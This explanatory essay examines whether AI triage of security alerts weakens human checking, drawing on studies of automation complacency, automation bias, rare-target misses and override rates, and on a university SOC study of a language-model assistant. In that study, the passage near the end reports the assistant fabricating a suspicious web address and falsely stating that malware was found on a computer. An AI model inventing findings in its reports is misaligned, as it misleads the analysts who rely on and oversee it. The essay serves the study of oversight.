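# Does AI triage erode the human oversight it is meant to support?

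## What is AI triage, and what is the human check on it for?

AI triage is the automated sorting of alerts or cases into those that a machine closes by itself and those that it passes to a person. Hospitals apply it to medical scans, insurers to claims, and security teams to warnings of possible attacks on their computers. The argument for it is that nobody can look properly at everything, so a machine should remove the cases that hardly need looking at and leave people more time for the rest. The argument against it is that people who work with such a machine may come to check less, agree with the machine more, and eventually lose the skill that made their checks useful. Whether that happens depends partly on what the person is there to do, and judging whether oversight has declined also requires knowing how well people did the job before the machine arrived.

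### Alerts, false alarms and misses

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Monitoring software compares network activity with rules or learned patterns and raises an alert when something matches, such as one computer contacting 250 others in quick succession or a long run of wrong passwords. A SOC analyst opens the alert, identifies the machine and user involved, reads the surrounding logs, and judges whether somebody is attacking. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which first-tier analysts sort the alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the serious ones, and a third tier hunts for intruders. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a security training organisation's yearly survey, put the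 typical SOC at only ten full-time staff.

A false alarm is an alert with no threat behind it. A miss is a threat that gets through, either because the software raised no alert or because a person or machine dismissed the alert. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader, reviewer or machine detects, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that they judge harmless.

Analysts use "false alarm" more narrowly than outsiders do. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, who distinguished false alarms from what one of them called benign triggers, which are alerts that fire as designed on activity with a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Other rules lack context. One practitioner had a customer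 who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The SOC could not switch the rule off, since a real attacker might use the same words.

Analysts need local knowledge to dismiss such alerts correctly. Another interviewed analyst described chasing a surge of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool somebody had installed without telling the SOC. Such knowledge is much of what a person can add to an automated verdict, and analysts build it by handling alerts.

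### How well people checked before AI

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed count of the alerts analysts receive. They studied four years of alerts from the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose rule-based network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. They tried to determine the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from the last twenty months. Benign triggers accounted for 49% and failed attacks for 27%, while 24% remained unexplained. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts, of which 1,101 came from a single break-in through a misconfigured database.

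The network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the full four years. The SOC learned of those four from users or other sources. All of these figures leave out alerts from individual computers, and they come from one research network that is unusually open to outside connections, so a bank would see a different mix.

Practitioners' own estimates are less extreme, but real threats are still a minority of the alerts they describe. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one lead analyst's guess at the share of alerts that are false positives, most of which the researchers attribute to benign triggers. In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, one respondent reported finding one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 per 200.

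The imbalance comes more from a low base rate than from bad software. The base rate is the share of cases that are real threats, diseases or faults. Suppose a million network events include ten attacks, and a detector catches all ten and correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless events. It still raises about 1,010 alerts, of which about 1,000, or 99%, are false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses the same reasoning to estimate that, with typical false-alarm rates and the data volumes of 2011, checking every alert would take more than 37,000 analysts per shift.

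Since no organisation employs them, some alerts go unread, but the share is hard to establish. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, puts it at nearly half and credits the figure to the 2025 SANS survey, but Crowley's 2025 report on that survey contains no such number. The other estimates come from companies that sell AI to SOCs and so have a commercial reason to report a high share. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55% of alerts went uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) covers a survey by Prophet Security that put the share at 28%. Respondents also may not all have meant the same thing by an alert. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, gives the median organisation in the Prophet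 survey roughly 100 alerts a day, a tiny fraction of the Illinois load. It seems safe to say only that a substantial share of alerts went unread in many SOCs.

Analysts can also misjudge the alerts they do read. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time, but they seldom gave a correct justification. This is a small sample from one SOC, but it suggests that analysts' judgement was fallible to begin with and that they often could not say what they based it on.

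Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded people cope by suppressing whole classes of alert with blanket rules, skimming by severity, and relying on the tool's own severity score. The best-known failure is the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. In Alahmadi and colleagues' account, a newly installed detection tool raised an alarm about the thieves' malware, and the SOC in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues regard this setting as common, because frequent false alarms make SOCs unwilling to let software act on its own.

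Medicine has a longer record of people dismissing automated warnings. When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, a risky drug combination or an excessive dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of such warnings. Expert reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The most common reasons doctors entered were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

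Any erosion of human oversight would start from a modest baseline, because people facing mostly false warnings already skipped or dismissed many of them before AI triage, sometimes rightly. AI triage could make people less watchful and still leave fewer threats undetected overall, so a fair assessment has to consider those two outcomes separately.

### A week with AI triage

Ndichu and colleagues distinguish four uses of AI in this work. Filtering removes alerts before an analyst sees them, prioritisation ranks the rest, correlation joins related alerts into one incident, and text generation uses a language model to summarise alerts or help investigate them. Only filtering formally closes cases, but ranking can have the same effect. If a team reads only the top thousand alerts, everything ranked lower is in practice dismissed without human review.

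SOCs already use AI widely, but often informally. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools in their SOC. Only 36% of all respondents had made the tools part of a defined workflow, while 43% used them without one.

In a hypothetical example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week, of which 50 are real. The AI escalates 1,000 alerts to people, including 45 real ones, and closes the other 9,000, including 5 real ones.

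| Pile | Alerts | Real threats | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Escalated cases | 1,000 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Closed cases | 9,000 | 5 | 1 in 1,800 |

The share of alerts that point to real attacks is higher in these numbers than in the Illinois data, where fewer than one in 10,000 alerts belonged to a successful attack, but lower than the surveyed practitioners estimated.

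AI triage saves a lot of labour. The SANS Institute's paper on AI and human collaboration allows ten minutes per alert. At that rate, a week's 10,000 alerts would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 people working full time, while the 1,000 escalated cases would take about four people. Without AI triage, a team of ten could read some 2,400 alerts a week and would have to leave the other 7,600 unread.

The machine escalates 45 of the 50 real threats each week, a sensitivity of 90%. A team that left a random 28% of alerts unread would miss 14 of the 50 before it had misjudged anything, and at 55% it would miss 27 or 28. Real teams skip the alerts that look minor, so they probably miss fewer threats than that, but the machine's five misses are not obviously worse than what came before.

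Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The machine sorts 9,040 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, or 90.4%. A machine that closed every alert would score 99.5%, because 9,950 of them are harmless, but it would miss every attack.

An analyst who opens closed cases at random will read an average of 1,800 for each real threat, and the machine will have been right to close all the others. Among the escalated cases, about one in 22 is real. Her experience of the machine will therefore be very different depending on which group of cases she reviews.

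### Where the person stands

A reviewer, the person who checks the machine's verdicts, can occupy one of three positions.

In the first arrangement, analysts decide all 10,000 alerts, each of which arrives with an AI label such as "probably harmless". They can in principle correct any mistake, including the five misses. But they make as many decisions as before, so the arrangement saves time only to the extent that they rely on the label instead of doing some of the work themselves. If they investigate each alert as thoroughly as they would have without the label, the SOC still needs 42 people.

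In the second position, the person decides only the escalated cases. The analyst can dismiss the 955 harmless alerts that the machine escalated, and she may wrongly dismiss some of the 45 real ones. She never sees the five real threats that the machine closed, so the SOC will catch at most 45 of the 50, however careful she is.

In the third position, spot-checking, the person reviews a sample of the closed cases. Most samples of practical size will contain none of the five misses, so a spot check is mainly useful for estimating how often the machine goes wrong. People also use spot-checking for monitors, which are AI systems that oversee the behaviour or output of other AI systems. Many organisations could combine spot-checking with the second position by having analysts decide the escalated cases during the day and sample the closed ones once a week.

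The human check therefore serves different purposes in different places. It may correct individual verdicts or measure how well the AI performs so that somebody can adjust or withdraw it. Organisations also legitimately want a person to be accountable for the decision, though sign-off alone doesn't catch attacks. Problems arise when an organisation designs a check for one purpose and relies on it for another, for instance by treating a weekly sample of 50 closed cases as protection against missed attacks.

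Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident handling and found that they preferred either entirely human or entirely automated handling to a mixture. Their preferences are weak evidence of how well people perform, but a reviewer who decides every case with a machine's verdict beside it is working in the kind of mixture these analysts did not want.

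### How the check can weaken

People who worry about AI triage often use "over-reliance" to refer to several problems with different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Automation complacency means checking a machine's work too little because it is usually right. For example, an analyst might be responsible for opening the logs behind a sample of closed alerts. After finding nothing wrong for two months, she starts reading only the machine's one-line summaries. Some reduction in checking is sensible if the machine is reliable, so to call her complacent, we need some idea of how much checking the remaining risk justifies.

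Automation bias means giving a machine's verdict more weight than the evidence warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Suppose an analyst opens the logs, sees a large transfer of files to an address nobody recognises, and closes the alert anyway because the machine has labelled it a routine backup. Unlike a complacent analyst, she checked the evidence, but she let the label outweigh it. In practice, the two problems overlap. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, treat them together and describe over-reliant analysts as failing to seek information that would confirm or contradict the automation.

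Rubber-stamping is formal approval by a person who adds no independent judgement. For example, a company might require a named analyst to approve every closed alert that concerns the payroll server. The alerts reach her in batches of 300 at the end of a shift, and she approves them all with one click. She may distrust the machine and know what to look for, but she doesn't have time to check. Training her to be more sceptical would not help, because the workload and the procedure cause the problem.

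Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. After three years of reading machine-written summaries, a senior analyst who could once reconstruct a break-in from raw logs can no longer work through the logs to test a summary that looks odd. Non-acquisition is the failure to develop the skill in the first place, because the machine does the work that would have taught it. A recruit who joins after the machine has taken over first-tier sorting never sees the thousands of harmless alerts from which her older colleagues learned what normal traffic looks like. Regular practice might restore the senior analyst's skill, but the recruit would need to be taught from the beginning.

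In the 2026 report on the SANS survey, Crowley raises a concern close to these last two, warning of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". This is an experienced practitioner's opinion about where loose adoption leads. The survey did not test whether analysts' skills had declined.

### Why an override rate proves nothing on its own

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are still checking will probably look first at the override rate, the share of machine verdicts that reviewers change, which is easy to collect. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve verdicts without checking them, or that they check carefully and the machine is nearly always right. A high rate may mean that reviewers are alert, that the machine is bad, or that reviewers dismiss its output out of habit.

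Two reviewers can have the same override rate even if one adds errors and the other removes them. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 verdicts, each either "real" or "harmless", and 20 are wrong. Each reviewer overrides 20 verdicts, a rate of 2%. The first picks her 20 at random. Since 2% of the verdicts are wrong, she corrects 0.4 errors on average and makes 19.6 correct verdicts wrong. The second corrects 15 errors and makes 5 correct verdicts wrong.

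| | Random reviewer | Discerning reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides when the machine is wrong | 2% (0.4 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Overrides when the machine is right | 2% (19.6 of 980) | 0.5% (5 of 980) |
| Errors left after review | 39.2 | 10 |

The first reviewer nearly doubles the number of errors, and the second halves it. They differ in how often they override the machine when it is wrong compared with when it is right. A reviewer who overrides at the same rate in both cases adds no information, however many verdicts she changes.

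Studies of drug warnings contain real examples of this. In Poly and colleagues' review, two studies of intensive-care units found similar override rates for drug-interaction warnings, about 87% in one and 92% in the other. Assessors judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% of them appropriate in the second. The studies may have differed in their warnings and in their standards of appropriateness, so the contrast doesn't necessarily mean that the second study had better doctors, but nobody could have predicted it from the override rates. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. A simple dashboard would have flagged these clinicians for ignoring the system, but 68% of their sampled overrides were appropriate.

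So measuring reviewers properly requires knowing whether the machine was right in at least some cases. The hospital researchers found this out by having experts review patients' records. A SOC could do the same for a sample of its alerts, or it could insert seeded cases, whose answers it already knows, and count how often reviewers catch the wrong verdicts among them. Both methods take more time than calculating the override rate, which is probably why the override rate is the figure most organisations have.

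## Why do people check a reliable machine less carefully?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise machines comes from cockpits, control rooms and psychology laboratories, and much of it is decades older than AI triage. It supports several explanations for poor checking. Attention drifts when nothing happens, and other work competes for it. People also rely on a machine's advice or lack of alarms instead of examining the evidence themselves, and they become harder to convince that something is wrong when real problems are rare. Some researchers add that checking a good machine less is often a sensible use of time.

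### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in chemical plants and similar industries. Engineers automate a process because a computer controls it better than a person does, then ask a person to make sure the computer is working. The computer may use more factors than the operator can, and work faster, so she cannot retrace how it reaches its decisions as it runs and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to control the process, it is unclear why it should settle which decisions are acceptable, and Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task".

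An operator who knows what a fault looks like still has to keep looking for it. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect the fault instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators don't monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A traditional remedy was to make operators write down the readings, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

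Bainbridge draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. The half-hour limit may also not apply directly to reviewing alerts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that appear only briefly, while a doctor can study a scan until she decides to move on. A closed alert is more like the scan, because an analyst whose mind has wandered can go back to the logs. If she misses something in them, fading attention is probably not the only reason.

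### Other work competes for attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people monitor automation less well as they get used to it. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the varying one.

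The constant group included people whose routine was constantly poor, so this result doesn't quite show that people neglect good machines. Steady performance seems to have mattered as well as high performance, perhaps because it gave participants no new reason to check.

The experimenters also tested the monitoring task alone, with no steering or fuel to manage. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, and missed them only when they had other tasks to do.

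Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments like these and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In their model, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of where attention goes, which depends on the person, the situation and the machine. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. If so, a SOC can't expect to solve the problem just by assigning review to senior staff.

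*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives an example from driving. In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot and admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". McNeill presumably knew more than most drivers about what the system could and couldn't do.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, made of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between constant and varying reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The model can't prove that people work the same way, but it suggests that ordinary learning could be enough to produce the pattern, without laziness or a careless attitude.

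AI triage should therefore weaken checking most where analysts review closed cases as an extra duty on top of a queue of escalated ones. That is a common-sense way to organise a SOC, and it closely resembles the condition in which participants in the 1993 experiment did worst.

### Silence and bad advice

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named the two forms of automation bias. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, and a commission error is following the machine's wrong advice. In AI triage, an omission error occurs when nobody looks for a threat because the machine closed the alert.

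*Automation*, Skitka's final report on this work, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when gauges went into the red, and signalled as they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

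Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. Even so, they did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with some entries calculated from Skitka's totals and error counts.

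| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88. The aided students scored 88.7, so their own checking added less than one correct response in 100. If they had handled the aid's 12 failures as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. Because the aid still improved the overall result, an organisation that looked only at the totals could easily miss how little the students' checking contributed.

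A person who makes a commission error may never have looked at the gauge, which would be complacency, or may have looked at it and believed the machine anyway. Asking her afterwards may not show which happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in simulated flights that pilots of computerised aircraft were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias may be slightly too pessimistic. In an earlier experiment with 144 students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about commission and omission errors reduced the former but not the latter. The difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, while a missing alert doesn't prompt her to look.

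### People miss more when targets are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when no machine is involved. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

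Mitroff and Biggs studied even rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

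*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) questioned whether rarity causes people to overlook targets. It found that people respond faster when targets are rare and that many of their misses are hasty answers, which they often caught when given a chance to correct their last response. Later work suggests that a chance to correct mistakes may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners are susceptible to it.

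AI triage makes real threats more common among escalated cases and rarer among closed ones. In the hypothetical SOC described earlier, threats make up 0.5% of all alerts but 4.5% of escalated cases, so analysts who decide only the escalated cases should, if anything, miss a smaller proportion of the threats in them. Among closed cases, the share falls to one in 1,800, or about 0.06%, which is lower than in most of the experiments. It is uncertain how much rarity affects the miss rate in either group, because the experiments tested people searching pictures and scenes rather than reading logs.

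### Demanding more evidence

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, offers one explanation of why people are more likely to miss a threat when threats are rare. The theory distinguishes between a person's ability to tell real threats from harmless cases and her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she calls a case real. If her criterion rises, she can miss more threats even if she is as good as ever at telling the cases apart.

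Suppose an analyst's impression of each alert amounts to a suspicion score. Harmless alerts score 0 on average and real threats score 2, and the scores in each group vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To do best, she should report every alert that scores above

1 + ½ ln(*N* / *W*),

where ln is the natural logarithm, *N* is the number of harmless alerts for each real one, and *W* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss.

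| Pile | *W* | Criterion | Real threats caught | Harmless alerts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the alerts are real | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Escalated cases | 1 | 2.5 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Closed cases | 1 | 4.7 | 0.3% | almost none |
| Closed cases | 1,000 | 1.3 | 76% | 10% |

The analyst's ability to tell threats from harmless alerts is the same in every row. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, so that *W* is 1, she should approve nearly everything in the closed pile, and she will catch about three in every 1,000 of the threats there. If she considers a missed attack as bad as 1,000 false alarms, she should catch about three-quarters of the threats, but she will also send back roughly 880 harmless alerts a week, almost as many alerts as the machine escalated.

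Real people probably don't move their criterion this far. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested a model from earlier research in which people with an automated aid shift their criterion toward its verdict, but by less than they should. Under that model, people sometimes give a machine too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

Researchers also disagree about whether a higher criterion explains the low-prevalence effect. People might instead stop searching sooner. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against early quitting, at least for searches of moving displays. The difference matters in practice because a reviewer with a higher criterion will miss more threats but raise fewer false alarms, whereas one who barely looks will become worse at telling threats from harmless items.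 Fewer false alarms will then not make up for her misses.

### When is less checking sensible?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A person with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that she checked too little.

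The objection can be put as an inequality. A person should check a machine's verdict when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check will catch the error, *L* is the loss avoided by catching it, and *c* is the cost of checking.

For a closed alert in the hypothetical SOC, *p* is one in 1,800. If a ten-minute check costs $10 of an analyst's time and catches 80% of errors (*q*), it is worthwhile when catching a missed threat saves more than $22,500. If the rarity of threats reduces *q* to 30%, that figure rises to $60,000. A more reliable machine can therefore weaken the case for checking in two ways, by leaving fewer errors to find and by making people worse at finding them.

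Checking can also harm other work. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. In a busy SOC, *c* should include the escalated alerts that an analyst could have read in the same ten minutes.

Some reduction in checking is sensible, but the experiments suggest that people often cut back too much. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and compared it with earlier participants' behaviour. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, which counts against the view that they were reducing their checks sensibly. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency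 would have made them less so.

Skitka's students had a weaker excuse for neglecting the gauges. They thought the aid failed to announce about 19% of events, when it failed on 6%, so overestimating the aid can't explain their neglect. The gauges were on the same screen, and glancing at them took little effort. The students also gained nothing visible from looking less, since they tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the task just as difficult.

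However, a student loses very little by missing a simulated gauge reading, so *L* may have been close to zero. People seem to respond to what is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. But Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, though that may only be because conscientious people tend both to feel accountable and to check.

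Distinguishing economy from complacency requires looking at how an analyst's checking changes, because her misses alone don't show which one is present. An analyst who is economising will check more after a software update or when an alert concerns the payroll server, and she will use the time she saves for something more useful. A complacent analyst will check as little in these situations as she does at other times.

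Her reasons for thinking the machine is reliable also matter. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, in which a track crew walked back to their work after lunch without having the line closed to trains. They had walked along it safely earlier that day and assumed they could do so again. They were weighing a risk, in line with the inequality, but one safe walk was very little evidence about the chance of being hit by a train.

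### Why sensible economy can still fail the organisation

An analyst who correctly judges what is best for herself may still check less than her employer needs. If a missed intrusion costs the company $100,000, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth about $44 on average, more than four times the $10 it costs. But the analyst gets hardly any of that $44. Checking takes ten minutes she could have spent shortening her queue, and if she approves a bad verdict, she may never find out.

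An analyst deciding whether to check a single alert will tend to leave out what the check could teach everyone else. The machine's error rate can rise when attackers change their methods or the vendor changes the software, and people who have stopped checking are less likely to notice. Finding one error might reveal that the machine has begun to dismiss a whole class of real threats, and correcting that would protect the company against many later attacks.

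Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In the experiment with 144 students, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs who shared responsibility for monitoring were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid did not flag and to follow its wrong instructions. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Another is that the second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to work through.

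## What has AI done to analysts' judgement in security operations centres?

The simulator experiments tested students, which leaves open whether working analysts behave the same way. Few researchers have watched analysts use AI on real alerts, and those who have mostly recorded how much the analysts used it. Their results suggest that experienced analysts read the AI's output and often disagree with it. But in nearly all the recorded disagreements, the analysts thought an alarm was exaggerated. None of these studies tested whether analysts would notice a real attack that the AI had labelled harmless.

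### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Two doctoral students joined the SOC of a large university as first-tier analysts, worked regular shifts for about 14 months, and built an AI assistant based on the work they saw. Most of their fellow analysts were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

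An analyst starts the assistant by giving it a ticket, the SOC's record of an alert. A language model then checks the outside address in the alert against reputation services, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted it, and traces that computer to its owner. It drafts a report with a verdict, a recommended action and the supporting evidence. The assistant can read the SOC's systems but can't change them or close tickets, so the analyst decides every case, and she can see the assistant's verdict when she does.

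The other analysts had access for the last four months. The SOC's managers chose people with at least six months' experience, to reduce the risk that they would miss the assistant's mistakes. Six analysts worked on the 108 tickets that the researchers examined, and three of them accounted for 100. The analysts used the assistant voluntarily and chose which tickets to bring to it, so they may have avoided the ones they expected it to handle badly.

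The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts reused all or part of the assistant's text in 98 tickets (91%), including 35 in which they filed the draft essentially word for word. They agreed with the assistant's verdict in only 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation in 74 (69%).

Analysts edited the assistant's drafts less than one might expect. Usually an analyst either kept a draft almost whole or wrote most of the report herself. Even analysts who deleted a recommendation tended to keep nearly everything above it. They seem to have found the assistant good at collecting evidence but less reliable at interpreting it. A manager who looked only at how much of the assistant's text remained would therefore overestimate how much analysts deferred to its judgement.

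### Nearly all the corrections ran one way

The table compares the assistant's verdicts with the analysts', with some entries calculated from the paper's totals.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed the assistant's verdict in 36 tickets, and in 34 of those they made it less serious. They never overturned a "benign" verdict or recommended a stronger action than the assistant had. Whenever they rejected its recommendation, they recommended doing nothing.

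Analysts moved 26 tickets from uncertain to benign and deleted the assistant's statements of doubt from them, often with good reason. Fifteen of these tickets came from a single rule that detects Cloudflare tunnels, which make a computer reachable from the internet without giving it a public address. Students on a university network often set up such tunnels, though they may look odd to an outsider. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no tool for finding this out.

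This is the sort of local knowledge that people are supposed to add to an automated verdict, but it can also become a habit. Banstola and colleagues' sample ticket for this rule includes a warning that a hacking group called BlueAlpha uses the same tunnels to control infected computers. An analyst who assumes that every tunnel belongs to a student will nearly always be right. The records would look the same whether she considered BlueAlpha each time or stopped thinking about it after the first few tickets.

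The two verdicts conflicted outright in seven tickets, and each time the assistant labelled the ticket malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear error by the assistant. In that ticket, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that shows users their internet address. Malware that steals passwords also uses such services, so the alert included a link to one example of that malware for reference. The assistant wrongly reported that this example had been found on the computer.

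The other six conflicts were judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The assistant labelled the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through. Both views are defensible, since a failed attack can be malicious and still need no response. The seven conflicts therefore can't all be counted as machine errors that analysts corrected.

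### Why use rose when the assistant attached screenshots

At first, the assistant described its lookup results in words. The descriptions were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In the first four weeks, the analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant.

On 28 May 2026, the researchers added software that opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft. Analysts ran the other 105 tickets over the next nine weeks and kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of them. In the last four weeks the researchers tracked, analysts used the assistant on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets.

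Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to how easily analysts could verify the evidence. If a language model writes that a reputation service has flagged an address, an analyst can't tell whether the model made this up unless she repeats the lookup. Ordinary software took the screenshots when it visited the service's page. The model handled only text, so it couldn't have fabricated them. Screenshots therefore reduced *c*, the effort of checking in the earlier inequality, from a manual search to a glance.

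Convenience probably helped as well. The analysts had always attached screenshots to their own reports, and reviewers expected them. The new feature saved the analysts that work, whether or not it made them trust the assistant more. Only three tickets date from before the change, which is too few to separate these explanations.

A screenshot is also limited as evidence because it confirms only what a service displayed. The analyst still has to judge whether the assistant looked up the right thing. In the malware mix-up, a screenshot of the lookup would have shown a genuine page about malware that had no known connection with the computer. If the assistant calls a real attack benign because it never opened the relevant log, the screenshots in its report may all be authentic, but they won't show what was in that log.

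### Did the analysts stay vigilant?

The university analysts were often not over-reliant on the assistant by the standard of Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review, because they looked for their own evidence. They added at least one screenshot of their own in 51 tickets, and in 12 tickets they found evidence the assistant's tools had failed to retrieve.

One analyst also caught a made-up web address in the assistant's draft. The assistant had listed the address as suspicious while investigating a tunnel alert, but it appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant, and conclude that their observations seem to ease the concern about excessive trust in AI.

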